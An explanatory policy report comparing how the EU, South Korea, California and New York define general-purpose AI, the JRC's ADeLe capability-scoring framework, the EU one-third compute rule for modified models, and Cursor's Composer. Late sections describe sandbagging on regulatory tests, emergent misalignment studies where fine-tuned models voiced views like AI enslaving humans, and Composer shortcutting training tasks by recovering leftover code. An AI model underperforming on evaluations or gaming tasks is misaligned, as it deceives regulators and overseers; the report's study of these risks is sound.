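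The image generator was trained with so little compute that neither state needs to consider its breadth. For a much larger one, it would be unclear whether a model that produces only pictures has "generality of output". South Korea's labelling rules suit image generators better, because a common worry is that people will mistake generated pictures for photographs. But Park points out that the rules do not apply to end users, who make most deepfakes, and that anyone can remove a visible watermark by cropping the image.

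The weather model has the most compute of the four, but it does not meet California's definition of a foundation model because its training data cover one subject and it produces only forecasts. Excluding it does little harm, since it cannot design a weapon or commit a cyberattack.

South Korea could reach a different result. The model passes the compute threshold and probably uses state-of-the-art technology. If a country relied on it for storm warnings, a serious error could endanger many people. Its developer might then have to assess the risks and report to the ministry. It is uncertain whether the ministry would apply Article 32 this way. Park describes the article as a rule for frontier AI, in line with the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

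New York's original bill would probably have applied to the weather model too. Training it would take about 170 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at half their top speed, which would cost more than $100 million at any price above 60 cents per chip-hour. The developer would have needed a safety protocol covering chemical weapons and autonomous crime for a model that can only forecast the weather. The legislature removed this problem, along with the distillation clause, by adopting California's definition.

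That revision reduces coverage most for the distilled model. If a large developer had made it from its own frontier model, the 2025 text would have required the developer to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and report safety incidents. Neither California's law nor the new New York law mentions distillation. Both count the compute used to modify "a preceding foundation model", but a student model has its own parameters, so the compute used to train the teacher probably does not count. If the developer built the student by fine-tuning an existing model, it would have to count the compute used to train that model originally.

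Article 32 of the Korean Act is also unclear about whether "cumulative" computation includes the training of a teacher model. The more natural reading is that it covers only the system's own training. In that case, the distilled model would have the same labelling duties as the small image generator, even though its abilities are close to those of a frontier model.

### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

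Output-based definitions like Singapore's are common. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have influence over AI but have no developer of the most advanced models, a criterion that excluded the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, databases of statutes and government guidance, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The search produced 101 relevant documents, including laws, guidance, national strategies and bills.

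The 101 documents reviewed contain 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI. These definitions appear in only 42 of the documents and come from 17 of the 20 jurisdictions. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none.

Definitions were even rarer in binding law, where only five of the twenty documents included one: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's Act and decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts. The other fifteen imposed obligations without defining the class of AI they covered.

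Schwab and colleagues compared each definition with six features of general-purpose AI: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on large amounts of unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance and potentially high impact. Just over two-thirds of the definitions did not mention a variety of tasks, and instead showed breadth by listing types of content. Eighteen included none of the six features because they defined generative AI only by what it produces.

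In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with definitions, a company must decide whether its model fits a written description, produces a listed type of content, or does both. Only the EU and South Korea also use compute thresholds and allow authorities to designate particular models.

Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also counted definitions of generative AI, which makes output-based definitions more common than they would be in a study limited to general-purpose AI. The EU was the only jurisdiction whose definitions covered all six features, but the researchers acknowledge drawing those features partly from the AI Act.

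Many of the definitions also leave it unclear whether a rule applies to a model or to a product built on it. Half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Eight refer only to "AI" or "technology", so the chatbot's developer and the company selling the contract-review tool could each argue that a duty belongs to the other.

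## Measuring how general a model is: the Joint Research Centre study

The European Commission's guidelines contain no method for measuring a model's range of tasks. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, asked outside experts to work on the problem. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a model's abilities directly and combining the results into one measure of generality. It leaves the choice of threshold to the authorities and does not represent the Commission's position.

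### Four earlier approaches

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), written when the AI Act was still a draft, assesses four ways to decide whether a system can do enough distinct tasks to count as general-purpose. Companies needed this help, as 45% of EU start-ups in a survey the paper cites considered their systems general-purpose under the draft definition, and 13% were not sure.

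One approach is for a regulator to publish an official list of tasks and set a minimum number that a model must be able to do, such as ten. But it is hard to decide what counts as one task. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements and a shorter list of about 300 broader work activities. The task statements list recommending economic policies separately from advising on them. The same model could score in the hundreds on the long list and in single figures on the short one. Someone would also have to keep the official list up to date.

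Another approach is to measure performance and count only the tasks a model does well. A basic autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the result would be poor. Benchmarks can measure quality, but regulators would have to agree on a metric and a pass mark for many tasks.

Uuk and colleagues also considered adaptability, meaning how easily a system takes on new tasks from an instruction or a few examples. They describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on the language model GPT-3. Players found that they could use the model's other abilities with the right prompts, which nobody could have done with a face-recognition system. But some systems without a fixed purpose cannot learn new tasks this way, and a test of adaptability would miss them.

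The last approach is to look for emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers train larger models. A model with 100 billion parameters may perform tasks that a one-billion-parameter model of the same design cannot. If developers do not know what their model will be able to do, they cannot confine it to a fixed set of tasks. But they cannot always tell in advance which models will have emergent abilities, and most of the evidence for emergence came from language models. A system with no emergent abilities may still be general-purpose.

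Uuk and colleagues recommended classifying a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches, although they thought these worked best together. They also warned that developers might fail the tests on purpose.

Burden and colleagues combine a count with a measure of performance, but they count abilities instead of tasks. A regulator using their method does not have to decide whether translating and summarising are one task or two, because both depend on understanding and producing language.

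### From fourteen abilities to four domains

The framework starts from 14 cognitive abilities that Tolan and colleagues listed in 2021, including memory, navigation, planning, communication and understanding other people's minds. Their list builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that many IQ tests are based on.

To reduce the work for developers, Burden and colleagues keep only four domains:

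- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful content;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples and learning from instructions; and
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Burden and colleagues regard these abilities as the minimum for a general-purpose model but accept that other researchers could defend a different selection. They leave out physical movement, for instance, because a model can do a lot of demanding mental work without a body. Leaving out planning is more debatable, since AI agents depend on it. They expect the test questions themselves to show whether a model can use its abilities to reach a goal.

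### Rating questions by what they demand

A model's benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, so 80% on one benchmark may reflect less ability than 50% on another. To avoid this problem, Burden and colleagues use ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a procedure that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Burden and all three co-authors also worked on ADeLe, so they are recommending their own method.

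ADeLe rates each question before any model answers it. For each ability, a written guide describes levels from 0, where the question does not require the ability, to "5+", with three sample questions per level. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest that one well-known puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader has to work out where Sally will look for it.

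Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks with 18 of these guides, because paying people to rate every new benchmark would cost too much. As a check, five people rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at 0.86 on average, out of a maximum of 1. According to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), about a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects such as law and physics. Others come from university admission tests, mathematics olympiads and medical calculations.

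To estimate a model's level for one ability, testers first set aside every question that requires a higher level of any other ability. For example, a question about the late fee in a long lease might rate 4 for comprehension and 2 for quantitative reasoning. A model that gets it wrong may have misread the lease, so the question is a poor test of quantitative reasoning.

Testers then calculate the share of correct answers at each demand level and fit an S-shaped logistic curve, which can be written as:

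P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here P(d) is the probability of a correct answer at demand level d, k is how steeply success falls as questions get harder, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the probability is one half. A model with an ability of 4 therefore answers about half of the level-4 questions correctly, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Only 3,785 questions were suitable for measuring this, and the model got 62% of them right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40%. The ability score would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

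The ratings also help to predict how a model will do on new questions. Given one question that a model will answer correctly and one that it will get wrong, a predictor using the ratings can usually identify which is which with at least 85% accuracy. This is good evidence that the levels measure something real.

### Comparing models with people

Burden and colleagues propose tying the levels to human performance, because an ability of 4 does not by itself show that a model is competent. Level l would correspond to questions that one person in 10^l can answer, so one person in 10 could answer a level 1 question and one in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question.

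For the easier levels, researchers could pay people on an online platform to answer a few hundred questions per domain. At level 5 they would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions or recruit specialists. The results would also depend on who they tested, because science questions look easier if all the participants have science degrees.

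The study's scores are on ADeLe's original scale, and calibrating them this way could make a large difference to the threshold. Burden and colleagues mention a human-normed score of 50% as one example of a pass mark. If that means questions half of people can answer, it corresponds to about level 0.3 on the proposed scale, since 10^0.3 is about 2. For their experiments they assume thresholds between 3 and 4, which on the proposed scale would require a model to cope with questions that only one person in 1,000 to 10,000 can answer. This seems far more than the AI Act means by "competently".

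### Combining the scores

Before any testing, the framework excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, speech or worked examples. The weather model would drop out here. For the remaining models, testers can average the domain scores and compare the result with a threshold. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average for n scores, s₁ to sₙ:

- arithmetic mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
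- geometric mean: (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean: n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

Alternatively, testers can set a pass mark for each domain and require a minimum number of passes. The table compares these rules for four invented models, with a threshold of 3 throughout.

| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | At least 3 in three of four domains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
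| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 2.29 | Yes |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.29 | No |

The model with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 has an arithmetic mean of 12 / 4 = 3, so it counts as general-purpose. Its geometric mean is the fourth root of 4 × 4 × 4 × 0, which is 0. The harmonic mean also falls to 0 as the lowest score approaches 0. Under the geometric or harmonic mean, the model is a specialist however much it improves in its three strong domains.

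With the arithmetic mean, strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Because ADeLe's scale has no upper limit, a model could qualify as general-purpose through a single exceptional ability. The model with scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1 has the same mean as a model with 3 in every domain, but most people would call it a specialist, since it might solve very hard mathematics problems and struggle to follow an ordinary letter.

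Using the geometric or harmonic mean excludes this specialist, but it may be too strict a test for the model that scores 4, 4, 4 and 0. If that model's only weakness is quantitative and logical reasoning, it might still translate, summarise, draft letters and search documents. The AI Act requires a general-purpose model to be able to perform a wide range of tasks, not to have every mental ability. Requiring a pass in three of the four domains gives more sensible results for both models.

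### Results for fifteen language models

Burden and colleagues tried the framework on 15 language models, using the ADeLe results that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The table lists the models from highest to lowest. Each model's geometric mean lies between its values in the two columns. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
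|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 2.63 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2.35 | 2.32 |
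| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, larger models scored higher, though the gains slowed as the models grew. Size predicted scores poorly across families. The distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the Llama model with 90 billion.

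Burden and colleagues also found that scores rose with training compute, but the compute figures in their chart, which run from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, look too low. By the study's own formula (6 × parameters × tokens), 10^22 FLOP would train the largest Llama model on only about 4 billion tokens, whereas one of the small models in the Commission's guidelines was trained on 36 trillion. The upward trend may well be right, but the chart can't be used to check whether 10^23 FLOP is a sensible threshold.

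The type of average made almost no difference. Burden and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Based on the averages in their table, all three means classify each model the same way at every threshold. They suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

This agreement depends on which abilities they tested. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the same averages to scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains, including memory, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. GPT-4 scored 27%, 0% and 0% on the same measures.

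GPT-5's geometric mean is so low mainly because it scored 0 in one of the ten domains, long-term memory storage. The mean would be 0 if Fourati had not replaced zeros with 10^-6. That value is arbitrary, and one ten times higher would raise the mean from 16% to 20%. GPT-5 is clearly general-purpose, so a geometric mean across these ten domains would make a poor legal test. The JRC study's means agree because the study leaves out the abilities in which language models were weakest.

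The choice of threshold affected the results much more than the choice of average. Eight of the 15 models qualify at either 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example of one that qualifies, but their table lists its score as 3.90, just below that threshold.

Even a threshold of 3 is hard to reconcile with the billion-parameter mark in recital 98 of the AI Act, because the smallest Llama model has about a billion parameters and scored 1.61. A threshold of 3 would also exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Uuk and colleagues treated ChatGPT as an obvious example of a general-purpose system when it still ran largely on GPT-3.5. Burden and colleagues say they assumed thresholds between 3 and 4 to limit how many models would qualify, which is a policy choice about how many companies to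 regulate and cannot be derived from the test results.

The number of passes required also affects which models qualify. For this part of the analysis, Burden and colleagues split comprehension from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning, which gave them six scores per model. Requiring a pass on all six excluded models that were weak in only one area, and the number that qualified fell quickly as the threshold rose. Because many models had similar scores, changing the requirement by one pass could reclassify several. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring about three of the four domains and reviewing the rule from time to time.

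### Problems with using the tests in law

The current version of ADeLe contains only text questions. Burden and colleagues want testers to examine each model in its own medium and would accept competence in any one medium, but someone would first have to create and rate suitable tests for images and video. An image generator could perhaps show logical reasoning by drawing a correct diagram from a description, but other ways are not obvious.

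This approach suits biological models even less well. A model that produces DNA sequences might fail the requirement to take instructions, or pass it and then be unable to answer the questions. Neither result would show that the model was narrow. A regulator would need a separate way to judge the breadth of the model's biological abilities.

ADeLe's questions come from published benchmarks, so a text model may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. One of the 18 scales rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, which helps researchers spot scores that may reflect memory. The scale does not show what data a particular company trained its model on. Burden and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly or adjusting the scores.

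Contamination raises scores, but a company that wants to avoid the duties for general-purpose models has a reason to score low. Deliberate underperformance on tests, known as sandbagging, is therefore the more serious threat. A company could train its model to fail questions that look like the official test, or submit a weakened version. If the model was just above the threshold, a few extra wrong answers would bring it below. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test environments with restricted access.

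The European Commission has since adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which could help. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, it can demand access to the model's parameters and order the company to switch off logging that could record the Commission's activity. This would make it harder for a company to notice a test and respond to it. But a company that considers its model a specialist system might argue that the regulation does not apply.

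Cost is a smaller problem than it seems, at least for text models. Answering 16,108 questions takes far less computing power than training a model, and Zhou and colleagues found that a reduced set, ADeLe-Light, gave consistent results. The comparison with human performance would be expensive, but a public body could pay for it once and share the results. Cost would be a bigger problem for small companies with image or audio models if they had to develop their own tests. Estimating training compute is still much easier than testing a model this way.

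### Later work and the Commission's plans

*Nature* published the ADeLe research on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The researchers found that many benchmarks test abilities other than the ones they are supposed to measure. They also concluded that differences in test difficulty partly explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, notes that the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a hard one. A law that required a model to pass "a reasoning benchmark" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the benchmark's difficulty.

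The summary reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed at new tasks. Researchers have also begun to use the ratings for other purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026, appendix) feeds them to a program that estimates, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail.

The JRC says its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission chose compute and type of output as its criterion. The 2026 regulation's chapter on evaluations does not name a benchmark. The Commission is also delaying technical standards for general-purpose models so it can first test the existing code of practice, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

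Benchmarks seem more likely to gain a formal role in identifying models with systemic risk. Article 51(3) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, provides for the Commission to supplement benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts. Another report in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining existing benchmarks into one measure to identify the most advanced models. The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk.

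ADeLe could help draw the lower line, between general-purpose and specialist models, without any change in the law. A company whose model meets the Commission's criterion could submit low scores in several domains as evidence for an exception. Because the company would benefit from those low scores, the Commission would have good reason to repeat the tests itself.

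## General models retrained or distilled into specialist ones

Companies often make a specialist model by training another company's general-purpose model further. Tests like the JRC's could show how general the new model is, but the EU also has to decide who is responsible for it. When a firm fine-tunes an open model on legal texts, for example, the original developer could keep all the duties, the firm could take them over, or the two could share them.

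Recital 97 of the AI Act accepts that a company may turn a general-purpose model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act does not state when that company becomes a provider itself. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rule for this based on training compute.

### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a company that changes someone else's general-purpose model and does not act on the original provider's behalf. According to the European Commission, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

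The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so a modifier that leaves the number of parameters unchanged reaches a third of the original compute by training on a third as many tokens. A fixed threshold would cover light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

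A modifier that does not know the original compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a third of the relevant general threshold instead:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk (a third of 10^25); or
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not (a third of 10^23).

Suppose a developer trained a base model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. The one-third threshold is 10^24 FLOP. The table shows three ways another company might modify the model.

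| Further training | Compute | Share of original | Above a third of the original? | Above the fallback value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each | 6 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.002% | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens of legal texts | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2% | No | Yes |
| 2 trillion tokens of computer code | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The company in the middle row has good reason to find out how much compute the original model took, because the fallback threshold is 30 times lower than the one based on the actual figure. The original provider may not have to tell it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes computing resources in the documentation for authorities, but not in its list of what providers must give to companies that build on their models. The company can still estimate the compute if it knows the number of parameters and roughly how much training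 data was used.

A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added, and if it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also belongs to the most advanced class, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the further duties for systemic-risk models.

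The original provider does not need the rule, because the Commission treats anything that provider does after the first large training run as work on the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API and the developer keeps the parameters, it can be less clear who modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control of the parameters may be an important factor. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office also considers operational control over the resulting system in a later FAQ.

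When it wrote the rule, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Successive modifications could also each stay below the threshold while adding up to a large change. If four companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last model would have had almost three times as much training compute as the original (1.3^4 ≈ 2.9).

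### Counting compute when a model learns from another model

The guidelines count training compute in two ways. The direct count covers only the operations that update a model's parameters. The cumulative count, used for systemic risk, covers nearly everything that improved the model's capabilities. The table applies both counts to work common in retraining and distillation.

| Computing work | Direct count | Cumulative count |
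|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier training of parameters that the developer started from | Probably | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stay private, including discarded samples | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No | No |

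Neither count includes the teacher's training. If a student model with 3 billion parameters learns from 2 trillion tokens written by a much larger model, its direct count is 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12, or 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is about a third of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to recognise general-purpose models. The count would be the same whether the teacher took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train.

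Generating the training data could take more compute than training the student. A teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at about two operations per parameter, needs 4 × 10^23 FLOP to produce 2 trillion tokens. Adding this to the student's own training compute would put the student well above 10^23. But developers include it only in the cumulative count, which they compare with 10^25. Even if the developer discarded nine samples for every one it kept, that count would be about 4 × 10^24.

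If the student inherits parameters from the teacher, however, the cumulative count includes the compute used to train the teacher. This would happen if a developer cut a large model down to 3 billion parameters and then trained what remained to imitate the original. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore have compute figures that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on whether the developer copied parameters or only outputs.

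Who does the distilling may also matter. The Commission's guidelines define a model's life cycle broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to separate one model from another. A student that a company distils from its own large model could therefore count as a further stage of that model, with the same duties. If an outside company trained an identical model from scratch, it would be a new model below the threshold. That model could still be general-purpose if it could do a wide range of tasks competently, but someone would have to show this. The clause that New York repealed would have avoided the problem for the largest developers by directly covering models distilled from frontier models.

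### Cursor's Composer

Composer, a coding model from Cursor, seems to be well above the one-third threshold. SpaceX's AI unit, which has owned Cursor since August, renamed the company's program for writing software Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Cursor wird Grok Build*).

Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 in March 2026 did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, the use of Kimi became known after a developer found a reference to it in responses from Cursor's API. A co-founder of Cursor acknowledged the omission. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

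The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi further. The team first continued Kimi's pretraining on mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a copy of the environment that Cursor's customers use. The model made several attempts at each task, and the team updated all the model's parameters to favour the better solutions.

Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi, but Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Cursor also used the model as its own teacher. Where the model had made a mistake, Cursor inserted a hint, then trained the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. The guidelines don't count a teacher's training even when teacher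 and student are the same model, presumably to avoid counting it twice.

Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, the company's own share of the compute for Composer 2.5 was roughly 85%.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute from the Kimi base | About 25% | 15% |
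| Share from Cursor's further training | About 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's compute compared with the base | 3 times | 5.7 times |
| Cursor's compute compared with the one-third threshold | 9 times | 17 times |

These figures come from the company and may include compute that the direct count leaves out. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts, and it is unclear whether this contributes "directly" to updating the parameters. The answer probably does not matter, because Composer 2 would pass the threshold if just over 11% of Cursor's added compute counted, and Composer 2.5 would pass if about 6% did.

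If Composer is a general-purpose model, Cursor is very likely its provider in the EU, even though customers can use Composer only through Cursor's own products. A company that sells a product in the EU with its own model inside has placed that model on the market. Cursor would need to document its changes and publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists those data as undisclosed.

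Composer may also be above 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and developers usually put the smaller number into the formula for such models. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, which K2.5 builds on, with 15.5 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, before any of the training that produced K2.5. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total was about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For Composer 2.5, it would be about 2 × 10^25. These rough estimates suggest that a company can turn a model below the systemic-risk threshold into one above it by training it to write code.

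Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit are also training a much larger model from scratch. The one-third rule will not apply, because the model has no earlier provider. If the new model is general-purpose, its developer will have to document all of its training.

### Does narrow training make a model narrow?

Cursor might argue that Composer is outside these rules because it is a specialist. Its technical report describes a model trained entirely for coding ability, and the benchmarks on the product page all concern software work. The Commission considered coding a narrow set of tasks in its April 2025 draft, although it later dropped the example.

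Unlike the model in that example, which was trained only on code, Composer began as a general-purpose language model. It can search the web, read and edit files, and run commands. Cursor says people also use it to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. One of its benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, includes tasks such as calculating chess moves. Composer does all this for programmers, but it could probably do much of it for accountants too.

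The European Commission said in a Q&A, published before the guidelines, that a model could have significant generality even if a developer had fine-tuned it to be particularly good at one task or in one domain. This seems right in principle, because a model can get better at one thing without forgetting everything else. How much it forgets depends on the training method.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained language models further on either code or mathematics and then tested them on other subjects. The models learned more about the new subject when all their parameters were updated, but they got worse at other subjects. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, they learned less and kept more of their earlier abilities. Cursor updated all of Composer's parameters, so Composer has probably lost some of what Kimi could do. But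 a model that scores somewhat lower in history or translation can still be competent at it, and the AI Act requires only competence.

Other modifications remove abilities more directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss three of these in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another of the JRC's external studies: unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge), pruning (deleting parts of it) and quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely). They expect pruning and quantisation to make most models worse, perhaps at enough tasks to affect their generality. They also stress that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them.

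Distilled models can be broad too. The largest distilled DeepSeek model in the JRC's earlier study had nearly equal arithmetic and harmonic means, which indicates fairly even scores across the four domains, even though DeepSeek had trained it mostly on worked solutions to reasoning problems. But DeepSeek started from an existing language model, which the study did not test before distillation, so the scores are not enough to determine which abilities came from the teacher model or which were lost in distillation.

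A model's initial training may therefore matter more than its later training. If the contract company trained a small model from scratch only on reviewed clauses, the model would be narrow, just as a chess engine distilled from a stronger engine can only play chess. If the company instead trained a small general-purpose model on the same clauses, that model could probably still write a recipe.

Narrow training can also affect how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect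 disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the implied intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on other narrow material, such as bad medical advice. It appeared in three model families, including in a model with only 500 million parameters. They could produce it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which adds very few parameters.

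These experiments measured the models' behaviour, not the number of tasks they could do, so they do not prove that a fine-tuned model stays general-purpose. They do show that training on one subject can affect a model's behaviour on others. Cursor saw a milder unexpected result within coding when it trained Composer 2.5 to rebuild deleted features. The model sometimes recovered the missing code from leftover files instead of writing it again.

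The experiments also suggest that the one-third rule can miss significant changes to a model. If Betley and colleagues' examples averaged 500 tokens, they totaled 3 million tokens, or about one part in three million of an original training set of 10 trillion. The one-third threshold would be roughly a million times higher. Yet a model that gives harmful advice in a fifth of its answers to some questions has arguably changed significantly.

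### Comparing a model before and after modification

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose looking at how a modification changes a model's behaviour. The Act already has a test for "substantial modification" of high-risk systems, which depends partly on whether a change alters the system's intended purpose. They explain that this test does not apply to general-purpose models, because these have no intended purpose in that sense.

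Their preferred method is to measure both versions of the model in the same four domains as the JRC's earlier study and add up the differences:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o₁ to o₄ are the original model's scores and a₁ to a₄ are the altered model's. Suppose the original scored 4 in every domain, and training on code changed the scores to 4.0, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8. The average would rise only to 4.15, because the loss partly cancels the gains. The sum of the absolute differences is 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.4, which better reflects how much the model changed. When successive modifications move each score in the same direction, their distances also add up, so a regulator could track the combined effect of several companies' changes.

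The other method compares the two models' answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is how often the models choose the same answer, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would do so. In the full version, both also use the probabilities the models give each option. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.71. It would be 1 if their answers were identical and 0 if they agreed no more often than chance.

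Pacchiardi and colleagues favour comparing abilities because it reflects broad changes and depends less on the choice of questions. CAPA would suit a regulator worried about one subject, such as biological weapons.

Either method would detect some changes that the one-third rule does not cover. A company could use unlearning to remove much of a model's knowledge with very little compute, and quantisation needs no further training. But a comparison of abilities might not detect a case like the insecure-code model, because a model can become hostile without getting better or worse at reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest also comparing models' tendencies, but leave this for future work.

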